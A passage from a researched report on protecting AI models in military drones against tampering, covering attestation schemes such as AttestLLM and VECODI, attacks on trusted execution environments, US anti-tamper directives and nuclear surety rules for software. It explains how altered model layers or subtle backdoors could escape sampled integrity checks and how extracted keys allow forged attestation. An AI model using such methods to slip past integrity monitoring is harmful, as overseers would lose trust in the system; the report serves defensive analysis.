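K is the device's secret key, KDF is a function that turns it into a fresh key for this one challenge, and HMAC is a hash that only someone with the key can compute. The verifier also holds a copy of K, so it can compute the expected answer. The guarding circuit monitors a few signals inside the processor and resets the chip at once if other software tries to read the key, jump into the middle of the measuring program or interrupt it. Malware could use an interruption to move from memory that the program has not yet measured to memory that it has.

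VRASED is unusual because its designers proved it correct with software tools. A model checker, a program that examines every state a design can reach, confirmed that the circuit enforces each rule. A theorem prover then showed that the rules together imply that the answer reflects all of the measured memory as it stood when the program started. They also imply that an attacker who controls all the other software on the device has only a negligible chance of producing a valid answer for memory contents the device does not have. In the process, the designers found a flaw in SMART, an earlier design of the same type, whose key could leak in the moment before the processor finished switching off interruptions.

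As the paper states, the proof assumes that the processor follows its specification, that the compiler translates the program faithfully and that HMAC is hard to forge. It excludes physical attacks. It also covers only a very small machine, with about 64 KB of addressable memory. The 270 MB image network from the previous section is about 4,000 times that size. VRASED could suit a sensor or a motor controller, but it won't measure a drone's main computer.

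Larger processors use trusted execution environments. Intel sells SGX and TDX for servers, AMD sells SEV-SNP, and Arm's designs include TrustZone. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* summarises their intended purpose as protecting data and computation even when an attacker fully controls the system's software. They can also hold an attestation key, so they are the natural place to check an AI model. However, they are far more complicated than VRASED, and a buyer cannot expect the same kind of proof for an entire environment.

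### Attesting a neural network

*AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to keep checking a language model while it runs. The method is meant for device vendors who want to stop resellers from swapping in another model. A trusted execution environment on the device checks the model and blocks it if a check fails, so a distant commander would need a further signed message to learn the result.

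Large models don't fit in TrustZone's protected memory, which is typically 10 to 32 MB. A model with eight billion weights fills 8 GB even at one byte per weight. A device can feed the whole model through the protected environment in pieces, but in the paper's tests this made each token, or unit of text, take about six to seven times as long to produce.

AttestLLM instead checks a few of the model's layers at a time. A language model is a stack of layers, each passing its output to the next. Before shipping the device, the vendor slightly adjusts every layer so that its outputs for certain secret inputs encode a watermark, a signature averaging 20 bits per layer. After every 100 tokens, the protected environment copies in a few randomly chosen layers (four of the 32 in Llama 3 8B), runs them on the stored secret inputs and reads their watermarks. If even one bit is wrong, it raises an alert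 and resets the device.

Zhang and colleagues tried this on six models of 1 to 15 billion weights, each compressed in two ways. Every layer of the watermarked models passed, while every layer of the unmarked versions failed. The watermarks changed accuracy by 0.15% or less on average. On the kind of processor found in phones, the checks added 8% to 9% to the time per token and about 7% to the energy.

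Checking only some layers gives an altered one a chance to escape. The paper's formula for that chance is:

P(escape) = [C(L − t, k) / C(L, k)]^r

L is the number of layers, t the number altered, k the number checked in each round and r the number of rounds. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If somebody has altered one layer of 32 and each round checks four, the layer escapes a round with probability 28/32, or 87.5%. It escapes 20 rounds, which take 2,000 tokens, with probability (28/32)^20, or about 7%. The chance falls quickly as the number of altered layers rises:

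| Layers altered, out of 32 | Escapes 1 round | Escapes 10 rounds | Escapes 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.5% | 26.3% | 6.9% |
| 2 | 76.2% | 6.6% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 56.9% | 0.4% | 0.001% |

In the paper's own example, which is more favorable to the method, an attacker who alters four of the 36 layers in Qwen3-8B has a 0.7% chance of escaping detection over ten rounds. That chance rises to 31% if the attacker needs to alter only one layer.

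These figures assume that every round picks its layers independently and unpredictably, that the alteration stays in place throughout, and that an altered layer always fails when checked. The last assumption is the most doubtful. In the tampering tests, Zhang and colleagues retrained either four layers or all 32, and every retrained layer failed. They report no test of a single flipped bit or of a backdoor built to leave ordinary outputs almost unchanged. A watermark reveals only changes that affect a layer's outputs on the stored inputs. Hashing four random layers per round would be just as likely to skip an altered layer, but would detect any changed bit in the layers it checked.

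AttestLLM also relies on the operating system to report correctly which parts of memory the model occupies. If that report is false, the device could present the approved layers for checking while running different ones. A vendor worried about resellers may accept this assumption, but a drone's owner should not rely on it if malware in the operating system is a concern.

Even if a model's weights are intact, malware could send a false label in place of the model's output. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having a small device sign each result. One block of code reads the sensor and runs the network without interruption, in memory that the device's ordinary software can't access while the block is running. TrustZone's protected part then signs the identity of the code and the model, the output, and a counter that prevents replay. The verifier doesn't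 need the image, so the device can send just a label and a short proof over a weak link.

The network code runs outside TrustZone's protected part, so a bug in it cannot expose the signing key. This separation also cuts the code that has to be trustworthy from 34,865 lines to 1,523.

On a cheap development board, a 76 KB image network took 1,161.76 milliseconds per image with the protection, 0.83 milliseconds (0.07%) longer than without it. Kiri and colleagues leave out the signature, which takes another 230 milliseconds, because the system they compare against would also have to sign its results. For an owner whose devices currently sign nothing, the protection would add about 20% to the processing time. They suggest processing several images under one signature to reduce the signing time per image.

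They also attacked their own prototype by trying to read and overwrite the protected memory, replay an old request, exceed the authorised number of requests and substitute the wrong model. The device blocked every attempt, though they ran only one test of each type. A more practical obstacle is that the chip can't respond to anything else for over a second while it handles an image. That delay is acceptable for a camera on a fence, but a drone's flight controller has to correct its motors many times a second. A drone would therefore need a separate chip for the scheme, or the extension that Kiri and colleagues sketch for allowing interruptions.

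### When the attacker has the machine

AttestLLM and VECODI both depend on the security of the underlying trusted execution environment, and commercial ones for servers have a poor recent record. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack called TEE.fail. With physical access and less than $1,000 of second-hand equipment, they extracted attestation keys from Intel machines whose attestation status was fully trusted and up to date. AMD's SEV-SNP is also vulnerable, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*. Anyone who holds such a key can forge evidence with a fresh nonce, a valid signature and the correct hashes, even if the machine is running different software.

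Neither manufacturer disputed the findings. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a short security notice, refers to two earlier attacks on machines with an older type of memory and repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. For the same reason, AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it "does not plan to provide mitigations". This position is defensible for a chip in a guarded data centre, but defence contractors also rely on these products, according to an Ars Technica article quoted in Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses*. If their equipment leaves the building, it loses the physical protection that the manufacturers assumed.

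De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) report in *DDRop* that a small, low-cost device fitted to a server can interfere with protected virtual machines on both Intel and AMD processors. They report that it can also forge attestation evidence on Intel's TDX, the environment that Spoczynski and Melara's GPU design relies on. The attacker must also control the server, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). These processors encrypt what they write to memory but can't detect whether what they read back is out of date, a weakness similar to the problem of old models with valid signatures.

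XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes an attack on SEV-SNP that requires only software, not physical access. It lets whoever controls the host machine read and modify a protected virtual machine's memory, or forge valid attestation reports. This is worse for AMD's customers than the physical attacks, because SEV-SNP is meant to protect a virtual machine from its host.

These results all concern servers. A drone's computer usually has a different and simpler processor, so they don't show that someone can extract the key from a particular drone. They do show that the label "hardware-backed" is little assurance against an opponent who has the hardware, as the enemy does when a drone crashes behind its lines. Chip makers have begun to respond, and *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, 2026) reports that AMD is building protection against physical attacks into its silicon. Anti-tamper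 design, which the next section covers, is meant to protect the whole unit.

The owner can limit the damage from a stolen key by giving each drone its own. The thief can then impersonate only that drone, and only until the verifier stops accepting its key, whereas stealing a key shared by the fleet would compromise every drone. A drone that returns after an unexplained absence can't use attestation to prove it hasn't been modified, because the enemy may have its key.

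### Out of contact, in large groups, on a battery

A drone whose radio is jammed cannot receive a nonce. Birkholz and colleagues describe an arrangement, which they compare to a passport, in which the drone attests to the verifier at base before launch and receives a signed result with an expiry time. It can then show that result to a forward control station or another drone, which needs only the verifier's public key to check it. The alternative resembles an employer's background check, where the station forwards the drone's evidence to the verifier and waits for the result. This gives more recent information but needs a working link to the verifier.

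A passport describes the drone as it was at launch. If the passport lasts three hours and somebody alters the drone ten minutes into the flight, it will remain valid for another two hours and fifty minutes. With a shorter limit, the passports of unaltered drones may expire during a long spell of jamming before they can be renewed. The right limit probably depends on the mission, and an armed drone should have a shorter one than a drone that only takes photographs.

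Attestation traffic becomes a problem in large groups. If 500 drones each exchange 1 KB with the verifier every minute, attestation takes up 67 kilobits a second, two-thirds of a 100-kilobit link. Birkholz and colleagues discuss devices made of several parts, such as a large network router, where one module collects evidence from the others and passes it on. A lead drone could do the same for its group. It couldn't forge the other drones' evidence, because each drone signs its own, but it could withhold that evidence. The lead drone could also check the others itself and send a one-line summary. This would save most of the traffic, but headquarters would have to trust the lead drone's report on the others. Collecting evidence is also harder with drones than in a router, whose modules have fixed connections, because drones drift out of range and get shot down.

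The verifier can also save effort by broadcasting one changing value to the whole group instead of sending each drone a separate nonce. Every drone includes the latest value it has received in its evidence. An attacker who delays the broadcast can make old evidence look fresh, and Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that detecting lost or reordered messages doesn't stop this.

Random sampling works less well for a fleet than for the layers of a model. If the verifier checks 50 of the 500 drones in each round, one altered drone has a 90% chance of escaping the first round and a 12% chance of escaping all of the first 20. AttestLLM can run 20 rounds in a single conversation. A fleet that attests once an hour would need most of a day, and the altered drone would have flown its mission by then.

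AttestLLM adds 7% to the energy used for computing, but a small drone's motors draw far more power than its computer, so the effect on flight time should be slight. An unattended sensor has no motors and must run for months on a battery, so signing every result could noticeably shorten its battery life. Kiri and colleagues point out that using a shared secret key, as VRASED does, takes less computation than signing. However, the verifier must hold the same key, so the capture of a forward post that checks a whole fleet this way could expose every drone's key.

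An attacker can also waste a device's time and power by sending it a stream of challenges. VRASED has an optional version that checks whether each request comes from the real verifier. Answering a challenge by radio can reveal where a drone is. The evidence also identifies the software version, which could help an eavesdropper choose an attack, so the drone should encrypt the evidence.

### A failed check and a missing one

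A commander may find that a drone's evidence doesn't match the reference values, or that no evidence arrives. A mismatch may mean that somebody altered the drone, or that a depot installed a new model before anyone updated the reference values. A missing reply may be due to jamming, a hill, a broken radio, or altered software that doesn't respond. If the rules treat a missing reply as a failure, an enemy with a jammer can ground the whole fleet without altering anything. If they treat it as a pass, anyone who alters a drone can avoid detection by keeping it from replying.

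The commander can be strict while the drone is on the ground. If it fails attestation, the unit can keep it back, reload its signed files, test it again and send it for examination if it still fails. The unit can also withhold what the drone needs to be useful until it passes. Birkholz and colleagues describe a manufacturer that ships a model encrypted and releases the key only after the device passes attestation, and a unit could do the same with a target list.

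The options are worse if a drone fails the check in the air. An order to return goes to the software that failed, and altered software may ignore it. The commander has more control over everything around the drone. Other drones and control stations can discard its target reports and stop sending it new ones, and friendly troops can keep out of its way.

The response can also be automatic. Birkholz and colleagues describe a protected timer that restarts a device unless fresh, satisfactory attestation results keep arriving. It is meant to free devices from malware that blocks updates, and it makes sense for a server. But a drone that loses its flight computer for several seconds at 100 metres will probably crash, and a jammer could bring down healthy drones by blocking the results. AttestLLM's reset poses the same danger unless the autopilot runs on a separate computer. Disabling the weapon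 or the AI model and letting the autopilot fly home would be safer, provided that hardware independent of the suspect software enforces the rule. Whoever approves the drone has to choose the response before launch, because the link needed to send a later decision may have failed.

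## Anti-tamper protection for captured equipment

Signature checks and attestation both rely on keys and fixed code stored inside the device. When a drone comes down in enemy territory, the enemy can work on those parts in a laboratory for months. Anti-tamper is engineering meant to stop or slow that work.

The United States publishes the rules of its anti-tamper programme but few of the techniques. The current rules are in Department of Defense Directive 5200.47E, *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015), which replaced memoranda from 1999 and 2001 and was last amended in December 2020.

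### What the US programme protects

The directive protects "critical program information" (CPI), which a companion instruction defines as the parts of a system that give US forces a technical advantage and would undermine that advantage if compromised. These parts can include software algorithms as well as hardware, so a target-recognition model could qualify.

How much protection critical program information (CPI) needs depends on how much harm its loss would cause and how exposed the system will be. A missile seeker that no rival can match needs strong protection if the missile sometimes lands unexploded, but the same seeker might need much less at a domestic test range.

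The office in charge of a weapon writes an anti-tamper plan. The plan lists the weapon's critical program information (CPI), including any inherited from other programmes, and how critical each item is. It also describes the protective measures, how evaluators will test them, and how the programme will manage its cryptographic keys. The military service or agency that owns the programme must then arrange an evaluation independent of the programme. This rule is sensible because an office short of time and money has an incentive to approve its own work.

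The Secretary of the Air Force runs the anti-tamper program for the whole Department of Defense and compares plans across it. An enemy who wants a particular radar component will look for it in the least protected system that contains it, so uneven protection wastes the money spent on the better-protected systems. Before any system containing critical program information (CPI) goes abroad, the Air Force and the Pentagon's policy office must confirm that it meets the anti-tamper requirements. A foreign buyer may keep the equipment for decades and is entitled to open the case for maintenance.

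The directive defines anti-tamper more narrowly than the name suggests. The definition covers engineering intended to "prevent or delay exploitation of CPI", so a measure that only delays exploitation still counts. The purpose is to hinder countermeasures, unintended technology transfer and "alteration of a system due to reverse engineering". That last phrase covers an enemy who studies a captured drone and uses the knowledge to change it, but not a depot technician who loads an unapproved file or anyone else who can alter a system without reverse engineering it.

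The focus on critical program information (CPI) leaves a larger gap. ZIR's recognition module learned from open-source data, and an American equivalent might run on a computer that anyone can buy. The American system's programme office could reasonably conclude that the module contains no CPI and needs no anti-tamper protection, even though changing its weights could make the drone attack the wrong vehicles.

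In practice, keeping a drone's software secret and preventing its modification overlap. An enemy who can't read the software will find it hard to change it in a useful way, and a case that keeps intruders out protects against both copying and tampering. But this overlap is incidental, so a programme could encrypt its model, never check it for changes, and still satisfy a plan written around secrecy.

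### Resistance, evidence, detection and response

Published standards describe four kinds of physical measure. Tamper resistance makes a device hard to open, and tamper evidence leaves visible signs that somebody tried. Tamper detection lets the device sense an intrusion, and tamper response makes it react, usually by erasing its cryptographic keys.

The Pentagon classifies much of the detail of its own methods. The best public yardstick is FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptographic modules, the components that store keys and carry out encryption. It has four levels, each of which adds to the one below:

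| FIPS 140-3 level | Physical protection, in outline |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality components |
| 2 | Visible evidence of tampering, such as seals or coatings |
| 3 | A strong enclosure, and erasure of secrets if someone opens a cover |
| 4 | Detection of intrusion from any direction with immediate erasure, and protection against abnormal temperature and voltage |

Level 2 is useful only if somebody later inspects the device. It suits a controller sent to a contractor for repair, but seals do not protect a drone that does not return. Equipment that an enemy may capture needs something closer to levels 3 and 4, and the protection has to survive a crash that may have destroyed the surrounding hardware.

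Devices erase keys rather than the data the keys protect because erasing a key is much faster. Overwriting the 16 GB example model would take about 8 seconds, whereas a 256-bit key is 32 bytes long, and without it the encrypted copy of the model in storage is unreadable. Key erasure is designed for secrecy, but it also protects integrity if the device erases the private key it uses for attestation, because the device can then no longer pass as a member of the fleet.

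Automatic erasure can also be triggered by mistake, since a hard landing or a very cold night might look like an intrusion to the sensors. If one flight in a thousand caused a false erasure, a force flying 5,000 sorties a day would disable five of its own drones daily, each unusable until a depot could load new keys. Making the sensors less sensitive would reduce that number but raise the chance of missing a real intrusion.

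A FIPS rating covers only what is inside the module's boundary, which may be a small part of the machine. A drone could store its keys in a well-protected level 4 module but run the AI model that identifies tanks on a commercial board with no physical protection. Buyers should therefore ask what the boundary includes before considering the level.

### What captured equipment has revealed

On 1 April 2001 a US Navy EP-3 surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter and made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan. The crew tried to destroy the secret material on board, partly with an axe and hot coffee, but had no formal training in how to do it. China returned the aircraft in pieces that July. US investigators found that the crew had destroyed only some of the material and judged it highly probable that China had exploited the rest.

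What China learned is less certain. Seymour Hersh reported in The New Yorker in 2010 that China had reverse-engineered the aircraft's operating system and used the knowledge to read American communications. He relied heavily on unnamed sources, and the US government has not confirmed his account.

In December 2011 Iran displayed a largely intact RQ-170, a secret American reconnaissance drone. President Obama confirmed the loss when he said the United States had asked Iran to return it. An Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor that Iran had made the drone land by feeding it false satellite navigation signals, while US officials blamed a malfunction. If the engineer was right, the drone's software may have been working exactly as approved, and anti-tamper protection could have helped only after the drone landed.

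Iran later said it had decoded the captured RQ-170's data, and it displayed copies of the aircraft. In 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone that it described as modelled on the RQ-170, which makes the claim of copying more believable, at least for the airframe. But copying an airframe doesn't require access to the aircraft's keys or software, and the public record doesn't settle whether the anti-tamper measures failed.

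Far more equipment has been captured in the war in Ukraine, though the public findings have so far been more modest. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency reported finding NVIDIA Jetson modules, small commercial computers that can run AI models, in Russia's V2U strike drone and in a version of the Shahed. Other specialists can check this against photographs of the parts. The agency also said that the V2U searches for and selects targets on its own, but that claim comes from one side in the war and is harder for outsiders to confirm. The reports mainly covered components and capabilities, and said little about whether the model weights could be recovered or how well the makers had protected them.

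In all these cases the captor mainly wanted to learn from the equipment or copy it, which supports the Pentagon's emphasis on secrets. None of these captures ended with an altered drone returning to its owner, so the case for worrying about that rests on reasoning about what an enemy could do. Cruder alteration is common, though. Soldiers on both sides in Ukraine have repaired captured drones and flown them against their former owners, which is the kind of reuse the VGI-9's PIN is meant to prevent.

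### One captured drone among thousands

An army that fields thousands of drones has to assume the enemy will capture some and eventually get past the protections on a few. Giving each drone its own key helps limit the harm when that happens.

Suppose the enemy recovers 200 drones from a fleet of 5,000 and has a 1% chance of extracting the keys from each. If every drone uses the same key, the enemy needs to succeed only once:

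P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − 0.01)^200 ≈ 87%

An enemy who extracted a key shared by the whole fleet could impersonate any of the other 4,800 drones. If every drone has its own key, the same effort yields two keys on average, both from drones already missing. This calculation treats each attempt as independent, but Oesch and colleagues warn that a method that works on one drone will probably work on others. Even then, unique keys confine the damage to the drones the enemy holds.

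The owner also has to notice each loss and stop trusting the missing drone's key. Anti-tamper protection needs to hold out only until that happens:

time to extract the key > time to notice the loss + time to inform the rest of the fleet

If a drone disappears at 10:00, its unit notices at 11:30, and the other drones get an updated trust list before they launch at 18:00, its anti-tamper protection has to last eight hours. Many kinds of equipment might hold out that long against an enemy who first has to find the wreck and carry it to a laboratory. If jamming keeps the list from reaching some drones for a week, they will keep trusting the missing drone, and its protection will have to last the whole week.

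Integrity is easier to defend than secrecy after a capture. An attacker with unlimited time may well defeat any physical protection, but an identity key extracted two years later is useless if the owner revoked it on the first day. Secrecy is harder to protect because every drone running the same version of a model carries the same weights, so encrypting them under a separate key for each drone doesn't help once the enemy has read them from one. Delaying the enemy still helps somewhat, particularly if the developers retrain the model every few weeks and the enemy gets only an old version. It helps much less with a sensor or chip design that will stay in service for twenty years.

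### The price of protecting something cheap

Programme managers have long been reluctant to adopt anti-tamper protection, even for expensive weapons. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2004 that managers were struggling to apply anti-tamper policy. Deciding which technologies were critical was subjective, and no organisation had a complete view across all programmes. Managers tended to treat anti-tamper protection as an extra requirement. The protection raised costs and delayed some programmes, especially those that added it late in development. One programme was waiting for separate funding before trying to add it, and another had trouble with the techniques and settled for less secure ones.

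When the GAO returned to the subject in 2008, it found that the Pentagon had done more to help programme managers but still lacked department-wide direction for carrying out the policy. On paper, the 2015 directive addresses much of that criticism by providing for a single executive agent, comparisons across programmes and independent evaluations. Outsiders can't easily judge how well it works because the plans and test results are generally not public.

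The cost of physical protection is harder to justify on cheap drones. If a strike drone costs $500 and protection adds $150, a $5 million budget buys about 7,700 drones instead of 10,000. The protection also adds weight, which on a small aircraft means a lighter warhead or a shorter flight. A commander who expects to lose most of the drones within days may prefer the extra 2,300 drones to the protection.

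Current US policy also favours low-cost systems. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unify its drone efforts, and the command's approved mission includes building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and "winning the cost exchange" (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). The anti-tamper directive is compatible with this because it calls for cost-effective protection, and for anti-tamper only "when warranted". But it also applies to urgent programmes, so urgency alone does not justify skipping the assessment.

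Unique keys, encrypted storage and signature checks cost much less per drone than enclosures and intrusion sensors, which must be bought for every unit. They take engineering effort at the start and some work to set up each drone, but add little or no weight. For a drone that flies once and explodes, these cheaper measures are probably enough, because the owner won't put it back into service and the main task is to prevent its keys from being used to compromise other drones. Reusable drones and sensors that sit unattended for months need physical protection more. So does anything that holds secrets shared by the whole fleet, though it would be better to keep those secrets off the drones altogether.

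### The clause for autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), requires designers to give an autonomous weapon's hardware and software "appropriate" system safety, anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity. What is appropriate depends on the possible consequences of an unintended engagement or of "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system".

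This design requirement is much closer to protecting behaviour than the CPI rules are, because an unintended engagement can be just as deadly whether or not the model that caused it was secret. For weapons that need senior approval, officials must review the anti-tamper design before formal development and verify that the mechanisms are in place before fielding. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in urgent cases, but the waiver provision doesn't cover the design requirement.

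However, the directive doesn't define anti-tamper or set a minimum level of protection. The clause refers designers to a cybersecurity instruction and a safety standard, and the directive's reference list omits the anti-tamper directive. A programme office that turns to the anti-tamper directive for a definition will find one based on CPI. The two policies would fit together better if the Pentagon stated that a model or safety limit can need anti-tamper protection because of what it controls, even if it contains nothing secret.

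Directive 3000.09 also requires testers to confirm that a weapon's autonomy software can be reprogrammed quickly, so that its owner can correct unintended behaviour. A drone with its model permanently sealed inside would fail that test.

The directive does not cover unarmed platforms. The clause therefore does not apply to a reconnaissance drone that identifies targets for armed drones, although altering its model could cause the same mistaken attack. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. If the Pentagon adopted that view, the requirement could apply to much of the equipment it now excludes.

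A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gave the deadline as early September. As of 2 December, the press had not reported a new version. The update may be late, or the Pentagon may have issued it without attracting attention. The 2023 clause is therefore the latest known wording, and there is no public indication of whether the update will keep, strengthen or drop it.

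That wording is worth watching. Senator Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, questioned whether the short deadline left enough time to analyze the risks, and pointed to the memorandum's aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". An official in a hurry could easily see anti-tamper engineering as one of those barriers.

Congress may limit the Pentagon's freedom to change its 2023 review process for autonomous weapons. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Whether this would preserve the anti-tamper check depends on how much of the directive's detail the final law keeps. The bill would also have the Pentagon's operational testing office check that autonomous weapons work against adaptive adversaries,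 although the Pentagon's budget request that year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

### When a captured unit comes back

Armies sometimes recover equipment they have lost. A patrol may find a ground robot that was behind enemy lines for three days, or an unattended sensor may start transmitting again after a week of silence. Neither US directive has a specific rule for returning such a unit to service. Directive 3000.09 does require further testing after changes to a system, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* gives machine learning as a possible cause of such changes. But the testing requirement helps only if the owner knows the system has changed.

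Erasing a recovered robot's storage and reloading the signed files works only if the start-up code and the chips that check the files are still sound, and the enemy had access to those too. Intact seals and an intrusion sensor that recorded nothing are encouraging, but they don't prove that nobody got in, because a skilled enough opponent may have avoided both. The robot's usual tests could also miss a backdoor that the enemy planted.

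A $500 drone is best scrapped, or stripped for motors and other parts that store no software. The owner of a million-dollar vehicle could replace every component that holds code or keys, enrol the new computer under a new identity and keep the old one for investigators. If that is too expensive, the vehicle can still be used for training, without weapons and off the operational network.

The decision is harder when nobody knows whether the equipment was captured. A sensor that was silent for a week may have had a flat battery. Treating every silence as a capture would soon use up the spare parts, so a unit needs to decide in advance how long each type of equipment can be out of contact before it loses its cryptographic keys. The limit might be an hour for an armed vehicle and a month for a weather sensor.

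## Nuclear surety and what carries over to AI

The rules for US nuclear weapons start from what a weapon could do by mistake or in the wrong hands. That is closer to the risk from a drone with an altered model than the starting point of anti-tamper rules, which is what an enemy could learn from a captured weapon. The nuclear rules also cover the technicians, guards and aircrew around the weapon. The Air Force publishes many of them, including a 60-page manual on software.

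### Always and never

A nuclear weapon has to work whenever the president orders its use, and it must never go off otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma, because steps that help meet one requirement tend to make the other harder to meet. For example, a lock that stops a thief can also stop a crew that hasn't received the code.

The four US safety standards deal with the "never" half. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2023) lists them, and each one demands "positive measures" to bring about its result:

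1. A weapon that is in an accident, or that a crew jettisons, must not produce a nuclear yield, which means an explosion equivalent to four pounds of TNT.
2. Nobody may deliberately prearm, arm, launch or release a weapon except on emergency war orders or at the direction of competent authority.
3. Nobody may do any of these things inadvertently, either in normal conditions or in credible abnormal ones.
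4. The weapons must have adequate security.

Prearming is a reversible first step in which a human operator consents to the weapon's use.

All of this together is called surety, which the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), an August 2026 order, defines as "safety, security, and use control". The order makes two departments responsible for it. The Department of Energy develops the warheads and the Pentagon holds them for most of their lives, so each has a say in whether the other's arrangements are good enough. A second Department of Energy order (2026) requires a combination of physical security, access controls and design features to prevent unauthorised use. Disputes the two departments can't settle go to the Nuclear Weapons Council, on which both sit.

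The numbers involved are very small. A criterion from 1968 allows a weapon less than one chance in a billion of detonating accidentally over its lifetime in normal conditions, and less than one in a million in an accident such as a crash or fire. The Air Force's risk scale runs from one in ten down to one in a trillion. Nobody can run a trillion tests, but engineers can combine the failure rates of separate barriers. Four barriers that each fail once in a thousand times would give:

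P(all four fail) = (1/1,000)^4 = 1 in a trillion

The multiplication works only if the barriers fail independently. If one fire can destroy two of them, the true figure is much worse.

"Always" is also hard to establish. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) argues that the US military's methods for estimating reliability may give commanders false confidence that nuclear strikes would go as planned.

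### Locks, pairs of people and seals

A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. President Kennedy ordered them in June 1962 for US weapons in NATO countries, where allied forces were often close to the weapons and American guards were few. A higher authority holds the code until it decides to release it, so the people who have the weapon don't also have permission to use it.

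The two-person rule, or two-person concept, applies the same idea to maintenance and handling. The 2013 version, as quoted in The President and the Bomb's *USAF, Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)*, was meant to ensure that a lone individual "cannot" perform an incorrect act on a weapon. The current version has the weaker but more credible aim of helping to "minimize and detect opportunities" for such an act.

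The rule requires both members of a two-person team to know the surety requirements of the task and be able to detect an incorrect act promptly. Both must also belong to the Personnel Reliability Assurance Program, which screens people for this work and continues to monitor them afterwards. Two people who have only interim certification may not form a team. People with a Sigma 14 clearance, which covers information about the weapons' vulnerabilities, may not join a team that has access to a weapon.

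If a lone person in a marked "no-lone zone" had the opportunity to tamper with something, that violates the two-person principle and somebody has to report it, even if no harm was done. For missile launches, the U.S. Air Force's *Department of the Air Force Guidance Memorandum to DAFMAN 91-118* (2023) requires the equipment itself to prevent any one operator from transmitting the authorisation and launch command.

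Seals help show whether anyone has touched a component. The National Security Agency develops tamper indicators for the most important parts, and the Air Force Safety Center certifies them. Simpler wire seals carry a distinctive mark or serial number. If a technician finds one broken, the unit must investigate. For one kind of maintenance at missile launch centres, the team must confirm the seal's serial number with someone off site when they close the seal and again when they open it.

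The Air Force also certifies components at two points. The Safety Center approves the design but has no duty to confirm that a factory built each part to that design, so each critical component needs a further check before it enters an operational system. According to the U.S. Air Force, if a unit has stored a critical component improperly, the component must be decertified unless an investigation "positively" rules out tampering. Connecting a critical component to uncertified equipment has the same result.

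That rule is useful because it keeps a nuclear component with an unexplained gap in its history out of service until somebody can show that nothing happened to it. A ground robot recovered from behind enemy lines is not subject to the same requirement.

### Which software is critical

The U.S. Air Force's software manual DAFMAN 91-119, *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020), is the part of nuclear surety closest to the problem of protecting a fielded AI model. It defines software broadly enough to include scripts, configuration files, external parameters and data files that affect what a weapon system does. The manual doesn't mention AI, but a file of neural-network weights would almost certainly fall within that definition.

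The central idea is the "critical signal", an action or message that deliberately moves the weapon towards use. The manual's examples include authorising, prearming, arming, launching and releasing. The order to make the weapon safe again also counts. Every signal that moves the weapon towards use must begin with an authorised human's action, and the programme office has to trace the signal's path through every component to the final effect.

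A component on that path counts as critical only if it interprets the signal or could alter it in a way that causes an erroneous activation or keeps the weapon from returning to a safe state. For example, a converter that changes an encrypted signal from one digital form to another has no safety impact, because it can't interpret the signal or change it in any meaningful way. However, ordinary code that shares memory with critical code also gets the strictest analysis, because a fault in one could spread to the other.

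Aircraft mission-planning software is exempt from the certification requirement, on the reasoning that a human operator establishes intent by entering the target data. This exemption matters more if planners start to use AI, because a model that recommended targets could heavily influence the outcome without handling a critical signal.

### Loading and changing it

The manual requires the system to assume that its programs have not loaded correctly until it receives confirmation. No software may run until the system has loaded and verified all of its instructions and start-up files. The system then reports the result to the crew. The manual also requires error-correcting memory and secure boot with a root of trust. If the software detects an unauthorised change to its own code while running, it must stop all critical signals and return to a safe state.

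A nuclear weapon is usually safest when it does nothing, whereas stopping a power station's controller can be dangerous. If a critical signal fails to get through to the weapon, the manual counts that as a loss of reliability and generally not as a safety problem. The safety problem arises when an operator withdraws consent but the weapon stays ready.

Several rules keep critical software small and predictable. Developers write it in Ada, C or C++, and it must occupy the same places in memory every time it runs. It must not contain unused code or be able to modify its own instructions or another program's. The rule against modifying instructions would exclude an AI agent that can edit its own instruction files.

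Only complete, certified versions of the software may go into service, and any change to critical software requires recertification. Moving it to a different processor or rebuilding it with different tools requires a new analysis, even if the source code is unchanged. When developers change a certified program that needs the strictest analysis, analysts must examine every component that connects to it.

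Less critical software can change more often. Its developers may use continuous delivery, releasing new versions as soon as automated tests pass, but only if their software sends no input to the critical software. The critical software may send status information out over a one-way connection. The Safety Center can still order a new analysis of unchanged critical software if enough small changes have accumulated around it.

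### Analysts who look for sabotage

The manual provides for three levels of checking:

| Type of check | Typical software | What the checkers look for |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safety cross-check analysis | Starts, alters or validates a critical signal, or shares memory with software that does | Faults, unintended actions and deliberate sabotage |
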